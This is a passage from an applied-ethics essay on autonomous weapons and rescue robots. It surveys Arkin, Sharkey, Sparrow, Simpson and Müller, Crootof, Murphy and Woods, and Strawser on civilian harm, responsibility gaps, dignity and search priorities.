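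Emotions can also distort soldiers' judgement. Those who have just lost a friend may want revenge, and frightened ones may fire at anything that moves. Arkin also describes scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information into what they already expect. He cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew believed that a fighter was diving towards them, although the ship's system had recorded the aircraft climbing. By contrast, when a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, the machine made the first mistake.

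Arkin suggests that robots serving beside soldiers could record and report abuses by either side, and that people might behave better if they knew this.

His evidence of how soldiers behave came chiefly from a survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, which the US Army Surgeon General's office published in 2006. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. Respondents with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those with low levels.

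Arkin also designed software, called an "ethical governor", to put the idea into practice. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. It blocks the attack if any rule forbids it or if no order requires it. If the attack passes, the software estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and an aiming point that would reduce it. It withholds fire if the expected harm is still too high for the value of the target. In one simulated test, based on a real decision by American forces in Afghanistan in 2006, a drone found a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because they were in a cemetery.

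Arkin proposed using such robots only for specific tasks, such as countering snipers or clearing buildings, and alongside soldiers rather than in place of them. He has also supported a moratorium on their use until researchers can show that the robots meet his standard.

The survey is weak evidence that robots would behave better than soldiers, though it is good evidence that soldiers fall short of ethical standards. It measured attitudes and self-reported abuse, most of it much less serious than killing, and included no robots. It also doesn't show how many civilian deaths result from anger and how many from misidentification. Suppose that soldiers wrongly kill ten civilians in every 1,000 encounters, four out of anger or fear and six because they mistake them for fighters. A robot that never acted out of anger or fear but made twice as many identification errors would kill twelve. It would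 be an improvement only if it killed fewer than ten by mistake.

Much of Arkin's argument also supports remote control. An operator ten kilometres away is as safe as the robot's software and can wait just as long before firing. Operators can still be angry at a comrade's death or tired at the end of a shift, so autonomy might still have an advantage over remote control, though probably a smaller one than over a frightened soldier at the scene.

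### Sharkey's answer

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield and a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, replied to Arkin in *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010) and *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012). He argued that Arkin's software depends on abilities that machines lack. A governor can block attacks on civilians only if something else has correctly labelled them as civilians.

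Sharkey argued that sensors could detect human beings but were little help in identifying which of them were fighters, especially when insurgents wear ordinary clothes. He added that no definition of a civilian is precise enough to program. The 1977 treaty defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants, which gives programmers few criteria to use.

Sharkey thought the deeper problem was understanding a situation. People read one another's intentions from subtle cues, and there is no end to the circumstances in which killing would be wrong. He gave the examples of children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. A detector that correctly identified every rifle would wrongly pick out those children.

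At the funeral, Arkin's governor did not fire on the mourners because its programmers had listed cemeteries among the places where it must not fire. Sharkey objects that nobody could complete such a list. If the same families had buried their dead in a field, the rule about cemeteries would not have applied. Murphy makes the same argument about disasters, and general-purpose models weaken both arguments in a similar way. A current model might well recognise a burial in a field from the shrouded bodies and bowed heads, but an enemy who knew this could stage one.

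Sharkey separated two problems of proportionality. The easy one is to choose the weapon and angle that do the least damage, and software can help with that. The hard one is to decide whether the attack is worth any civilian deaths at all. He pointed out that military advantage and lives have no common unit of measurement, so he thought an accountable commander should make this judgement.

Sharkey also objected to Arkin's vocabulary. Arkin's design included a component, modelled on guilt, that restricts a robot's use of weapons after it has caused unexpected harm. Sharkey argued that such terms encourage people to credit a machine with moral understanding it does not have. He noted that a machine without anger also lacks compassion, and that compassion sometimes leads soldiers to spare people they could lawfully kill.

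Sharkey was describing the sensors and vision software of around 2010, so his statements about what machines could not recognise can no longer be relied on as general claims. His argument about proportionality depends much less on the state of technology. The point about compassion is hard to weigh because nobody counts how often soldiers choose not to fire.

### A comparison that could decide between them

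Arkin compares an imagined future machine with real soldiers, and Sharkey compares existing machines with legal requirements. Neither comparison shows whether machines would make civilians safer. That would require comparing soldiers on the spot, remote operators and machines in the same encounters, under the same rules of engagement.

The organisers would record every attack on a civilian or on someone surrendering or wounded. They would also record every lawful target that each group did not attack, because a machine that never fires would otherwise score best. The encounters would need a realistic proportion of civilians, since the detector at the start of this section appears very accurate when half the people are fighters. They should also include situations that the designers have not seen and an opposing team that tries to fool the software. Another group of operators should supervise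 the machines, to measure how much of the benefit of a human check is lost when operators rely too heavily on the machines.

Such a trial would have to be large. If soldiers wrongly attacked in 1 per cent of encounters and machines in 0.5 per cent, the organisers would need about 4,700 encounters for each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. By comparison, the final of the triage challenge had 54 casualties in its market. Simulation could provide enough encounters, but soldiers in a simulator do not fear for their lives, so it would understate the human failings on which Arkin's argument relies. Investigators could correct for this only with good records of what soldiers do in real combat, which armies rarely release.

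The judgements in the right-hand column of the table have no set of correct answers to score a machine against. Organisers could instead ask a panel of experienced commanders and military lawyers to decide each case independently. If the machine disagreed with the panel's members no more often than they disagreed with one another, it would have passed a reasonable test for those cases, though Sharkey could still object that the machine had not reasoned as the panel did.

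Even then, average error rates would not be enough. If one soldier mistakes a camera tripod for a missile launcher, another may recognise it, but a thousand drones with the same software would all make that mistake, and on the same day if the army used them together. An army that adopted drones with a lower average error rate than soldiers would therefore also need a way to detect a shared fault and ground the whole fleet before the next attack.

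## Responsibility for harm and the decision to kill

An army that finds a fault in its drones can ground them and correct the software. If the fault has already killed a family, the surviving relatives will also want to know who is to blame. For some weapons, there might be nobody to blame, and according to one influential argument, this is reason enough not to use them.

### Sparrow's argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) starts from the premise that an army can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, especially those of civilians. He argues that killing people without anyone having to answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives deserve to know who decided and why. The condition also has a practical basis, because the rules against war crimes will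 restrain nobody if courts cannot identify anyone to prosecute.

The condition allows for accidents, since people sometimes die in war without anyone being at fault. But Sparrow thinks an army must not use a kind of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly surrendering. The aircraft has identified them correctly. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so he asks whom a court should try instead.

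The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

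The officer who ordered the mission seems a more natural person to hold responsible. Officers who order artillery fire accept that some shells will land off target, and they are responsible for the people those shells kill. Sparrow agrees that this comparison holds for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But he argues that the more a machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to hold an officer responsible for its choices.

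The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that it makes sense to hold someone responsible only if they can be punished, and that punishment requires the ability to suffer. An army could dismantle the aircraft, but this would not be punishment unless the aircraft suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. If engineers built such a machine, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges Sparrow's argument about punishment, but even if a robot could deserve punishment, relatives might still want a person to answer for the deaths.

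Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to bear the blame themselves. He thinks that simply declaring the commanding officer responsible would be unfair to the officer, but that holding nobody responsible would be unfair to the dead.

### How much autonomy the argument requires

Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than its title suggests. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, point out that it covers only machines sophisticated enough to choose their own ends but unable to feel pleasure or pain. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he conceded that his argument probably assumed a stronger form of autonomy than many planned weapons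 would have.

The argument therefore does not apply to a drone that keeps following a tank its operator has marked. A drone that searches an area for tanks and selects one is a harder case, but it still serves a purpose that people gave it. Software now commonly pursues goals by means its developers did not foresee, so surprising behaviour is a more pressing problem than it was in 2007. But carrying out an order in an unexpected way is different from rejecting it in favour of other ends. An officer who knows that a weapon may carry out orders in unexpected ways accepts that risk by using it, much as an artillery officer accepts that shells may stray.

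Where the argument does apply, armies can respond by not building weapons that choose their own goals. Few commanders would want such a weapon anyway, because it might disobey orders.

### Commanders who release what they cannot control

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from the example of child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted and armed children. Simpson and Müller think it obvious that the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. The children's partial independence does not excuse the adults who armed them. Similarly, someone who lets a learner drive off alone in a car is negligent, even if the learner can nearly drive.

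Simpson and Müller accept that responsibility gaps exist elsewhere. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys in England murdered a toddler, James Bulger. Simpson and Müller say nobody was fully responsible if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder. But those parents had not armed their sons or sent them out to kill, whereas a commander who launches an autonomous weapon does the equivalent of both.

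This is a good answer to Sparrow's claim that officers cannot be responsible for what they do not control. If people release something dangerous, they can be responsible precisely because they will not be able to control it. How much blame they deserve depends on what they knew about the risk.

Suppose tests show a weapon attacks the wrong target once in every 1,000 attacks. An officer who orders one attack can truthfully say that a mistake was very unlikely. Over 500 attacks, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39 per cent, and over 5,000 attacks it is more than 99 per cent. Whoever approves the weapon for a campaign of that size therefore knows that it will almost certainly attack someone wrongly, though not whom or when. The decision to kill that person may belong more to whoever approved the weapon than to the officer who launched it.

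Criminal guilt is harder to establish than moral responsibility. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon that patrols the sea for enemy warships and sinks a cruise ship. A person commits a war crime only by acting wilfully, which courts usually take to mean intentionally or recklessly. If nobody did so, no individual would be guilty of a war crime, regardless of the number of deaths.

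Military law also holds commanders accountable for their subordinates' crimes, but Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that this would rarely help when a robot causes the harm. Commanders are liable only if they knew or should have known of a crime and failed to prevent or punish it. A robot has no criminal intent, so strictly speaking it cannot commit a crime. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that intent, knowledge or recklessness is especially hard to prove when a machine behaves unpredictably.

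Unpredictability can also count against an officer. An officer who sends a weapon into a crowded town, knowing that nobody can predict what it will attack there, looks reckless. The same officer might be blameless for using it in an empty stretch of sea, within limits that thorough tests supported. The gap in criminal law is therefore widest where everyone took reasonable care. The same gap exists for ordinary weapons, since a court would not convict a careful gun crew because one shell had a hidden defect.

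### Sharing responsibility

Sparrow looks for one person who can bear the responsibility, but several people might each bear part of it. Simpson and Müller use a bridge as an example. Engineers have to build it to a required standard, officials have to inspect it, and drivers have to respect the weight limit. If a bridge with a five-ton limit collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector as well. But if the bridge met a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood swept it away, nobody is to blame.

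Applied to weapons, their account gives the following results.

| What led to the wrongful death | Who is to blame |
|---|---|
| The government set no standard for reliability, or one that was too lax | Public authorities |
| The weapon did not meet the standard because of poor design or testing | The engineers |
| An officer used the weapon outside its approved conditions | The officer |
| Everyone met a justified standard, but a rare error still occurred | Nobody |

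The last row is still a gap, but Simpson and Müller think that deaths without anyone to blame can be permissible if the weapon exposes civilians to less risk than human soldiers would and that risk is as low as technology allows. They also distinguish blame from other forms of responsibility. A company that sells a malaria drug with rare but serious side effects may owe compensation to a patient who suffers them, even though it did nothing wrong in selling it.

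Simpson and Müller's condition about risk to civilians is meant to prevent an army from making its soldiers safer by endangering civilians. They consider a population of 20 million in which each person has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 are likely to die. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Deaths fall to about 11, yet the million have reason to object, because the policy makes them less safe for the sake of everyone else. A second policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest. About ten people die, and everyone is safer than before. Simpson and Müller argue that robots can be acceptable only if they resemble the second policy, with soldiers gaining more safety than civilians but civilians gaining some too.

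Sparrow objected in 2016 to judging a weapon by whether it kills fewer civilians than soldiers do. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters is not excused because other soldiers kill three. He also denied that civilians consent to autonomous weapons if they prefer them to undisciplined troops, because the attacker has forced the choice on them. These objections are strong against excusing negligence but weaker against excusing the rare errors that remain after every reasonable precaution, because any army that fights will make some, with or without robots.

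Sharing responsibility also lets people shift blame. Officers can blame the software, engineers can blame the officers' instructions, and officials can say they relied on the engineers' tests. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024) treats each person and decision behind a use of force as a point where an army can apply accountability or fail to. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any gap in accountability results from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices, not from the technology. This seems right about many gaps. An army can record who approved the weapon, what tests it passed and what limits the commander set, and it can refuse to launch if any of these is missing. But if nobody could reasonably have prevented an accident, good records don't make anyone guilty of it.

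### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens propose filling the responsibility gap by agreement. Before an army uses an autonomous weapon, a senior military or political figure would publicly accept responsibility for everything the weapon does, including attacks in which that person had no part. They call this "blank check" responsibility and present it as a burden that comes with holding a prestigious office. They do not endorse the weapons.

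Their proposal deals well with Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because the person would know the terms and could refuse the role. It might also make the weapons safer, since a defence minister who would lose office after a massacre has a strong reason to demand more tests. But it would only have that effect if the person who signs has the authority to delay or stop the weapon. If an army gave the role to a junior officer, it would have someone who had agreed to take the blame for other people's decisions, and it would have little incentive to be careful.

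Accepting responsibility in advance may not give victims what Sparrow thinks they deserve. A minister who signed a document two years earlier can apologise, resign and explain why the army bought the weapon, but cannot explain why the weapon bombed these particular people. Criminal courts also cannot convict people merely for agreeing to take the blame. The arrangement therefore works better for political responsibility than for guilt.

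### Liability without a guilty person

States can be liable even when no individual is guilty. Crootof proposes "war torts", modelled on domestic tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongs without proving a crime. Courts developed much of that law during the Industrial Revolution, when useful but dangerous machines injured large numbers of strangers. She argues that a state should pay for serious violations of the laws of war by its autonomous weapons, even if nobody intended them. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) also looks to state responsibility to answer the supposed gap.

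States have compensated families for such deaths before. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed when the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down their airliner. It did not accept legal liability, and no court found anyone guilty.

Whether compensation encourages care depends on the amount. Suppose a safeguard adds $2,000 to the price of each of 10,000 drones, or $20 million in all, and would prevent 50 wrongful deaths. A government that considered only cost would buy the safeguard if compensation were more than $400,000 per death. If compensation were $50,000 per death, going without the safeguard would be cheaper. The payment therefore has to be high, or other penalties have to accompany it.

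Enforcement is the main difficulty. Crootof acknowledges that ways to hold states accountable for such harm are relatively undeveloped, and a government that denies bombing a town is unlikely to compensate its residents voluntarily. Crootof (2022), in a later article also titled *War Torts*, shows that the problem is not limited to robots. Under existing law, nobody is liable when a lawful attack unintentionally harms civilians. A civilian who loses a home in such an attack may therefore be unable to claim compensation, whether a pilot or an autonomous drone carried it out.

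### Whether a hurried operator is more answerable

Putting a person at the controls closes the responsibility gap only if that person understands what is happening and has a real chance to act otherwise. Sparrow doubted that this would always be so. He described pilots who rely on software to mark approaching aircraft as friends or enemies, and asked whether they would be responsible for firing if the software was wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado was in a very similar position and had about a minute to decide.

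Some armies may allow even less time. In 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds checking each person whom a program called Lavender marked for attack in Gaza. The Israeli army denied using software to identify militants. If the account is right, an officer could approve 180 targets in an hour. The officer would formally have decided to kill each person, but could hardly explain any of those decisions except by saying that the software had recommended it.

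Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the system and of the organisation that designed it. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), points out that many armies mainly combine people with AI instead of using weapons that act alone. Misplaced blame may therefore be more common than having no one to blame.

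An officer who spends a week setting the limits of an autonomous mission may be more answerable than an operator who presses a button every 20 seconds, because the officer has time to study the area, question the test results and refuse. But the operator has the important advantage of seeing the target shortly before the attack. If white flags appear on the screen, the operator can hold fire, while the officer's instructions may not cover that case. An army that wants people to be answerable needs to give operators enough time to act on what they see, and should hold whoever set the pace responsible if operators don't get that time.

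### Murphy and Woods's three laws

Rescue roboticists have focused less on blame after an accident than on what people owe one another before they send a robot. In 2009, Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed replacements for the three laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Asimov's robots must not harm people, must obey them unless this would cause harm, and must protect themselves unless this conflicts with the first two rules. These rules assume that a robot can recognise people, understand their orders and foresee harm. Woods explained in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) that Asimov had used the laws as a literary device, building plots around situations in which they failed.

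The replacement laws give the main duties to people:

| | Murphy and Woods's law | In a collapsed building |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People may not deploy a robot unless the people and robot together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics | The team checks the robot, plans for a lost signal and appoints someone to watch for danger |
| 2 | A robot must respond to people as appropriate for their roles | The robot obeys its operator, answers a survivor's questions and ignores an intruder's commands |
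| 3 | A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it hands over control smoothly and complies with the other two laws | The robot stops at a hole and lets the operator take over |

The first law gives designers little excuse to call an accident unforeseeable. They may not know which cable will snag or where the radio will fail, but they know such failures will happen and can prepare for them. Murphy and Woods recommend safety plans, checklists and onboard recorders that show investigators what the robot was doing when something went wrong. They criticise robotics researchers who ask for forgiveness after a test instead of permission before it. In 1995, a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to cross the United States in a self-driving car without getting all the necessary permits, and officials stopped the team in Kansas.

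Woods illustrated the third law with a robot at a ledge. The robot should normally refuse to drive off, but a person may need it to do so and must then be able to take control easily. The law therefore supports both more autonomy and more human control. It also allows for expendable robots, because it lets the right person sacrifice the machine.

The laws are more useful for guiding a rescue team than for settling blame. The requirement to meet the "highest standards" is hard to apply to a new machine for which nobody has written standards, and an imperfect robot may be the only way to reach someone before they die. The team at the German chemical plant probably met the spirit of the first law by rehearsing beforehand and leaving unsuitable equipment behind. Murphy and Woods also place responsibility on everyone who develops, deploys and operates the robot, so an inquiry would still have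 to divide it among them, as it would with weapons.

### What rescuers and survivors can expect of a robot

Researchers have studied the ethics of rescue robots much less than the ethics of weapons. A search of the literature published since 2001 found only six peer-reviewed papers that discussed it in any depth, none from before 2008. *Robotics and autonomous systems in public realm* describes the concerns in this literature as high-level and generic. Some of the most concrete evidence comes from *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue*, for which Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues held workshops with rescue workers to find out which values were at stake and where they conflicted.

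Responsibility is less clear when a rescue robot acts without supervision. If it injures a survivor, the cause may lie with the operator, the software developer or the manufacturer. Rescuers also worry that a robot's camera may record their own mistakes and expose them to criticism they would otherwise have avoided. Many legal systems protect rescuers who act reasonably and in good faith, but a recording can still damage a reputation. Murphy and Woods's recorders therefore need rules about who may see the footage, or crews may be tempted to switch them off.

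Trust depends partly on whether people can predict one another. Firefighters who have trained together usually know what a colleague will do next, but autonomous robots often surprise even their designers. People who trust a useful robot too little won't use it, but trusting one too much can be dangerous, as when volunteers followed a robot to an unfamiliar exit although some of them had just seen it lose its way.

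Robots also collect private information. Their cameras show injured bodies and the insides of people's homes, and their sensors may record how stressed the rescuers are. Harbers and her colleagues think the benefits of collecting this information in an emergency largely outweigh the harm, as long as it stays within professional rescue organisations and serves only the rescue. Too much caution about privacy can also do harm. After the 2005 London bombings, agencies failed to share useful information partly because they misunderstood the Data Protection Act.

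Harbers and colleagues also warn that people tend to misjudge what robots can do, which may give them false hope that a robot will save a particular victim. A survivor lying injured in the dark may be terrified when a machine suddenly arrives with no person in sight. If it speaks, the survivor may think that rescuers are just behind it when they are still hours away. A fluent language model could strengthen this impression. The robot should therefore explain that it is a machine, whether a person is listening, and what will happen next, without promising a rescue that nobody can guarantee.

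If the robot loses its signal while talking with a survivor, it should usually go back to report the find, but the survivor may feel abandoned. The robot could explain why it is leaving and drop a light or a small radio. These measures are simple, but designers will include them only if they think of the survivor as someone who interacts with the robot and not just as something it finds.

### The claim that a machine should never decide to kill

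Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even if it were clear who was responsible and the machines made no mistakes. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered the reasons for it. He compared the decision to a court judgment, where a defendant would be entitled to have people weigh the case even if a program could predict every verdict correctly.

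Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, wrote in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify it. In later work he argued that such weapons violate their targets' dignity because they treat people as data to process and give them no chance to appeal to an attacker's humanity.

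The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has also expressed concern about dignity and the loss of human agency in decisions to kill. In a statement to the UN Security Council released in November, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric opposed any weapon that would put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

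In a 2016 article, Sparrow tries to give this objection a firmer basis by drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war, anyone who intentionally does something to another person must treat that person as a human subject. When a machine selects a person as a target, nobody seems to have made a decision about that person.

The strongest reply is that killing someone with a shell or a mine is no more respectful. A gun crew may never see the people it kills, and whoever lays a mine cannot know who will step on it. Sparrow concedes much of this. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between its target and the officer who launched it, and an officer who fires a cruise missile at map coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably does not know who is there. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a response also titled *Robots and Respect*, call the supposed difference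 between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". They add that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, and autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, using those weapons would be consistent with respect.

Comparing what the person who makes the last decision knows about the target shows how far the reply succeeds.

| Weapon | What that person knows |
|---|---|
| Rifle | What the target looks like and is doing at that moment |
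| Drone that follows a marked vehicle after losing contact | What the vehicle was doing when contact failed |
| Artillery shell | That someone reported enemies at a position, perhaps minutes earlier |
| Autonomous drone that searches an area | What kind of target it will look for, and where |
| Landmine | That someone may step there, perhaps years later |

An autonomous drone that searches a small area for five minutes may differ little from a shell in this respect, while one that spends a week searching for people across a province is closer to a mine. The comparison with mines also gives critics some support, because most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, though mainly because they harm civilians. Someone who objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity can consistently object to these mines too, but will find it hard to justify rejecting every autonomous weapon while accepting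 long-range artillery.

Sparrow's remaining argument is that what counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a dead enemy, for example, causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Since many people find it repugnant for robots to kill human beings, he argues, sending a robot to kill someone also expresses contempt. He admits that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics might like, but thinks it is enough to justify a treaty.

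Simpson and Müller reply that conventions change. People who disliked self-checkout machines soon got used to them, and few now regard artillery as more disrespectful than fighting face to face. Simpson and Müller expect people's horror at killer robots to fade in the same way. It might, but people have not come to accept every weapon they once found horrifying. If respect depends on convention, a treaty that people observe could also preserve the present attitude.

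Defenders of the dignity argument also have to say whether they would accept more deaths to uphold it. Suppose that soldiers would kill eight civilians in taking a village and autonomous weapons would kill five. Using soldiers would then kill three more civilians, who might well have preferred that the weapons be used. Asaro and Heyns could reply that some ways of killing are wrong whatever the total, just as few people would let a state execute defendants without trial even if trials led to more mistakes. This reply is most persuasive for weapons that seek out individual people. It gives hardly any reason to object to a weapon that shoots down uncrewed drones, since nobody is aboard them.

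### Who is searched for last

The order in which rescue robots search can determine who dies, even though the robots do not decide to kill. Martim Brandão and colleagues described a drone that looks for victims and delivers medicine after a disaster. It has to return to a base in the city centre to recharge, so it searches nearby first. If mostly students live in the centre and older people live further out, the drone will find many people quickly, but the last people it reaches will be those least able to wait. This pattern results from the location of the charger and the instruction to find as many people as possible, not from any instruction to neglect older people.

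Suppose that 60 people are trapped in the centre and 40 on the outskirts, and that the drone can search only one district immediately.

| District | Chance of survival if searched first | Chance of survival if searched second |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, 60 people | 90 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Outskirts, 40 people | 70 per cent | 40 per cent |

Starting in the centre saves 60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.4 = 70 people on average. Starting on the outskirts saves 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.7 = 76, even though the drone finds fewer people in the first few hours. The fairer order also saves more lives here, and the problem is that the drone has the wrong goal.

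Better programming does not settle every case, because software can calculate the consequences of each choice but people have to decide which principle to follow. If delay reduced survival in the centre to 65 per cent instead of 80, starting on the outskirts would save only 67 people, three fewer than starting in the centre. A commander who wants to save the most lives would then leave the older people until last, while one who gives priority to those in the greatest danger might still start with them.

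The dignity argument has less force in disaster response than in war. Sending a drone to search one street before another is not meant to kill anyone, and somebody has to be last whoever sets the order. Software may also be fairer than a tired commander who unconsciously favours a familiar neighbourhood. It can update the order within seconds of a new report, which is a good reason to let it plan the details.

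Relatives are still owed an explanation, as they are in war. The incident commander should therefore choose the principle for deciding where to search first before the search begins, and someone should check how it affects different groups. For example, a system that looks for mobile phone signals will tend to overlook young children, and one that listens for answers in a single language may miss people who do not speak it. When two places have equal claims, drawing lots is fairer than always starting with the one nearest the robot's charger.

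Removing a place from the search is more serious than putting it last. A person in the last building on the list may still be alive when rescuers arrive, but if software wrongly marks the building as empty, nobody may come. The robots that assessed casualties in recent trials made too many mistakes to be trusted with that decision. A person should make it and record the reason, so that someone can answer a family who asks why nobody searched their house.

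## The duty to send a machine and the fear that it makes force easier

Families may also ask why a person went where a robot could have gone. In *Moral Predators* (2010), the American philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that sending the person can be wrong. He was writing about military aircraft, but the argument also applies to fires and collapsed buildings.

### Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk

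Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk is that anyone who orders another person to do something worthwhile must not expose them to a risk of death that doesn't help achieve the goal. If an air force can hit a target equally well with a crewed aircraft or a remotely flown one, putting a pilot in the cockpit only adds a risk of death, so under this principle the air force has a duty to use the drone.

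This duty holds only if the action is just, so it does not entitle an aggressor to attack more safely. It also applies only if the drone can do the job without a significant loss of capability, and Strawser accepts that stronger moral reasons can outweigh it. He rejects the objection that it is unfair to kill people who cannot strike back. According to The Other Side of History's *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), a blog post on the paper, he replies that a soldier with a just cause has no obligation to an unjust enemy to face a minimum level of danger.

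Strawser thinks the objections to autonomous weapons are strong enough to override the principle, which might otherwise seem to require them because they would protect the operator too. "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible," he said in UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*. He also denies that drones must lead to autonomous weapons, because countries can keep one and ban the other.

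His principle supports autonomy less strongly than it supports remote control, because remote control has already removed most of the danger. Suppose a pilot on board an aircraft has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying on a mission and a distant operator has a one-in-a-million chance. Remote control removes 99.9 per cent of the risk, which leaves autonomy at most 0.1 per cent to remove. This holds for an operator in Nevada but not for a Ukrainian drone pilot a few kilometres from the front, whom Russian forces are trying to find and kill. In that case, the principle favours software that reduces the number of pilots needed near the front, unless a longer cable or better radio would let them move back.

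In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen extends Strawser's principle to psychological harm and guilt. He argues that if autonomous weapons obeyed the laws of war as well as remotely controlled ones do, using them would spare operators trauma, and engineers and officials would share the blame for mistakes. He compares guilt to pain, saying it is better for 100 people to feel one unit each than for one person to feel 100.

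Sparing operators trauma is a benefit, but spreading guilt may remove a useful restraint. An operator who will have to live with a killing has a reason to check the target again. Riesen replies that diluted responsibility cannot make a machine careless. But it could make the people who test and launch the machine careless.

### What the duty requires of rescue services

Rescue work has killed many people whom a machine might have replaced. Rescue roboticists often cite the figure of 135 rescuers killed after the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. The table compares that earthquake with three other disasters.

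| Disaster | Rescuers and emergency workers killed | How they died |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico City earthquake, 1985 | 135 | 65 drowned while searching confined spaces that flooded |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | 28 | Acute radiation sickness, within months of the emergency work |
| Warehouse fire in Worcester, Massachusetts, 1999 | 6 | Two got lost in smoke while searching, and four died looking for them |
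| World Trade Center, 2001 | 343 firefighters | Most were in the towers, helping people to leave, when the buildings fell |

Strawser's principle applies most clearly to the warehouse. The firefighters went in to look for two homeless people who had already left, and a robot that could withstand the heat and send back thermal images might have shown that the floors were empty. But two thirds of the 512 deaths in the table happened at the World Trade Center, where firefighters were climbing stairs and guiding people out. No robot could have replaced them, so totals like this greatly overstate how many rescuers robots could save.

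CRASAR's *Mexico City hospital collapse* warns that bomb-disposal robots are often too big for the gaps left when floors fall flat on one another, and that the heaviest models could endanger survivors by setting off a second collapse.

A slower robot may protect the crew but lower the trapped person's chance of survival. Suppose that chance is 60 per cent with a crew of four and 50 per cent with a robot. If each rescuer has a 1 per cent risk of dying, sending the crew instead of the robot leads to 0.04 rescuer deaths on average but saves 0.1 more trapped people. That risk serves a purpose, so the principle does not forbid it. If each rescuer's risk is above 2.5 per cent, sending the crew loses more lives on average than it saves.

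### How safety could make force more likely

Strawser's principle compares two ways of carrying out a mission that someone has already decided on. The main objection is that having the machine changes which missions leaders order.

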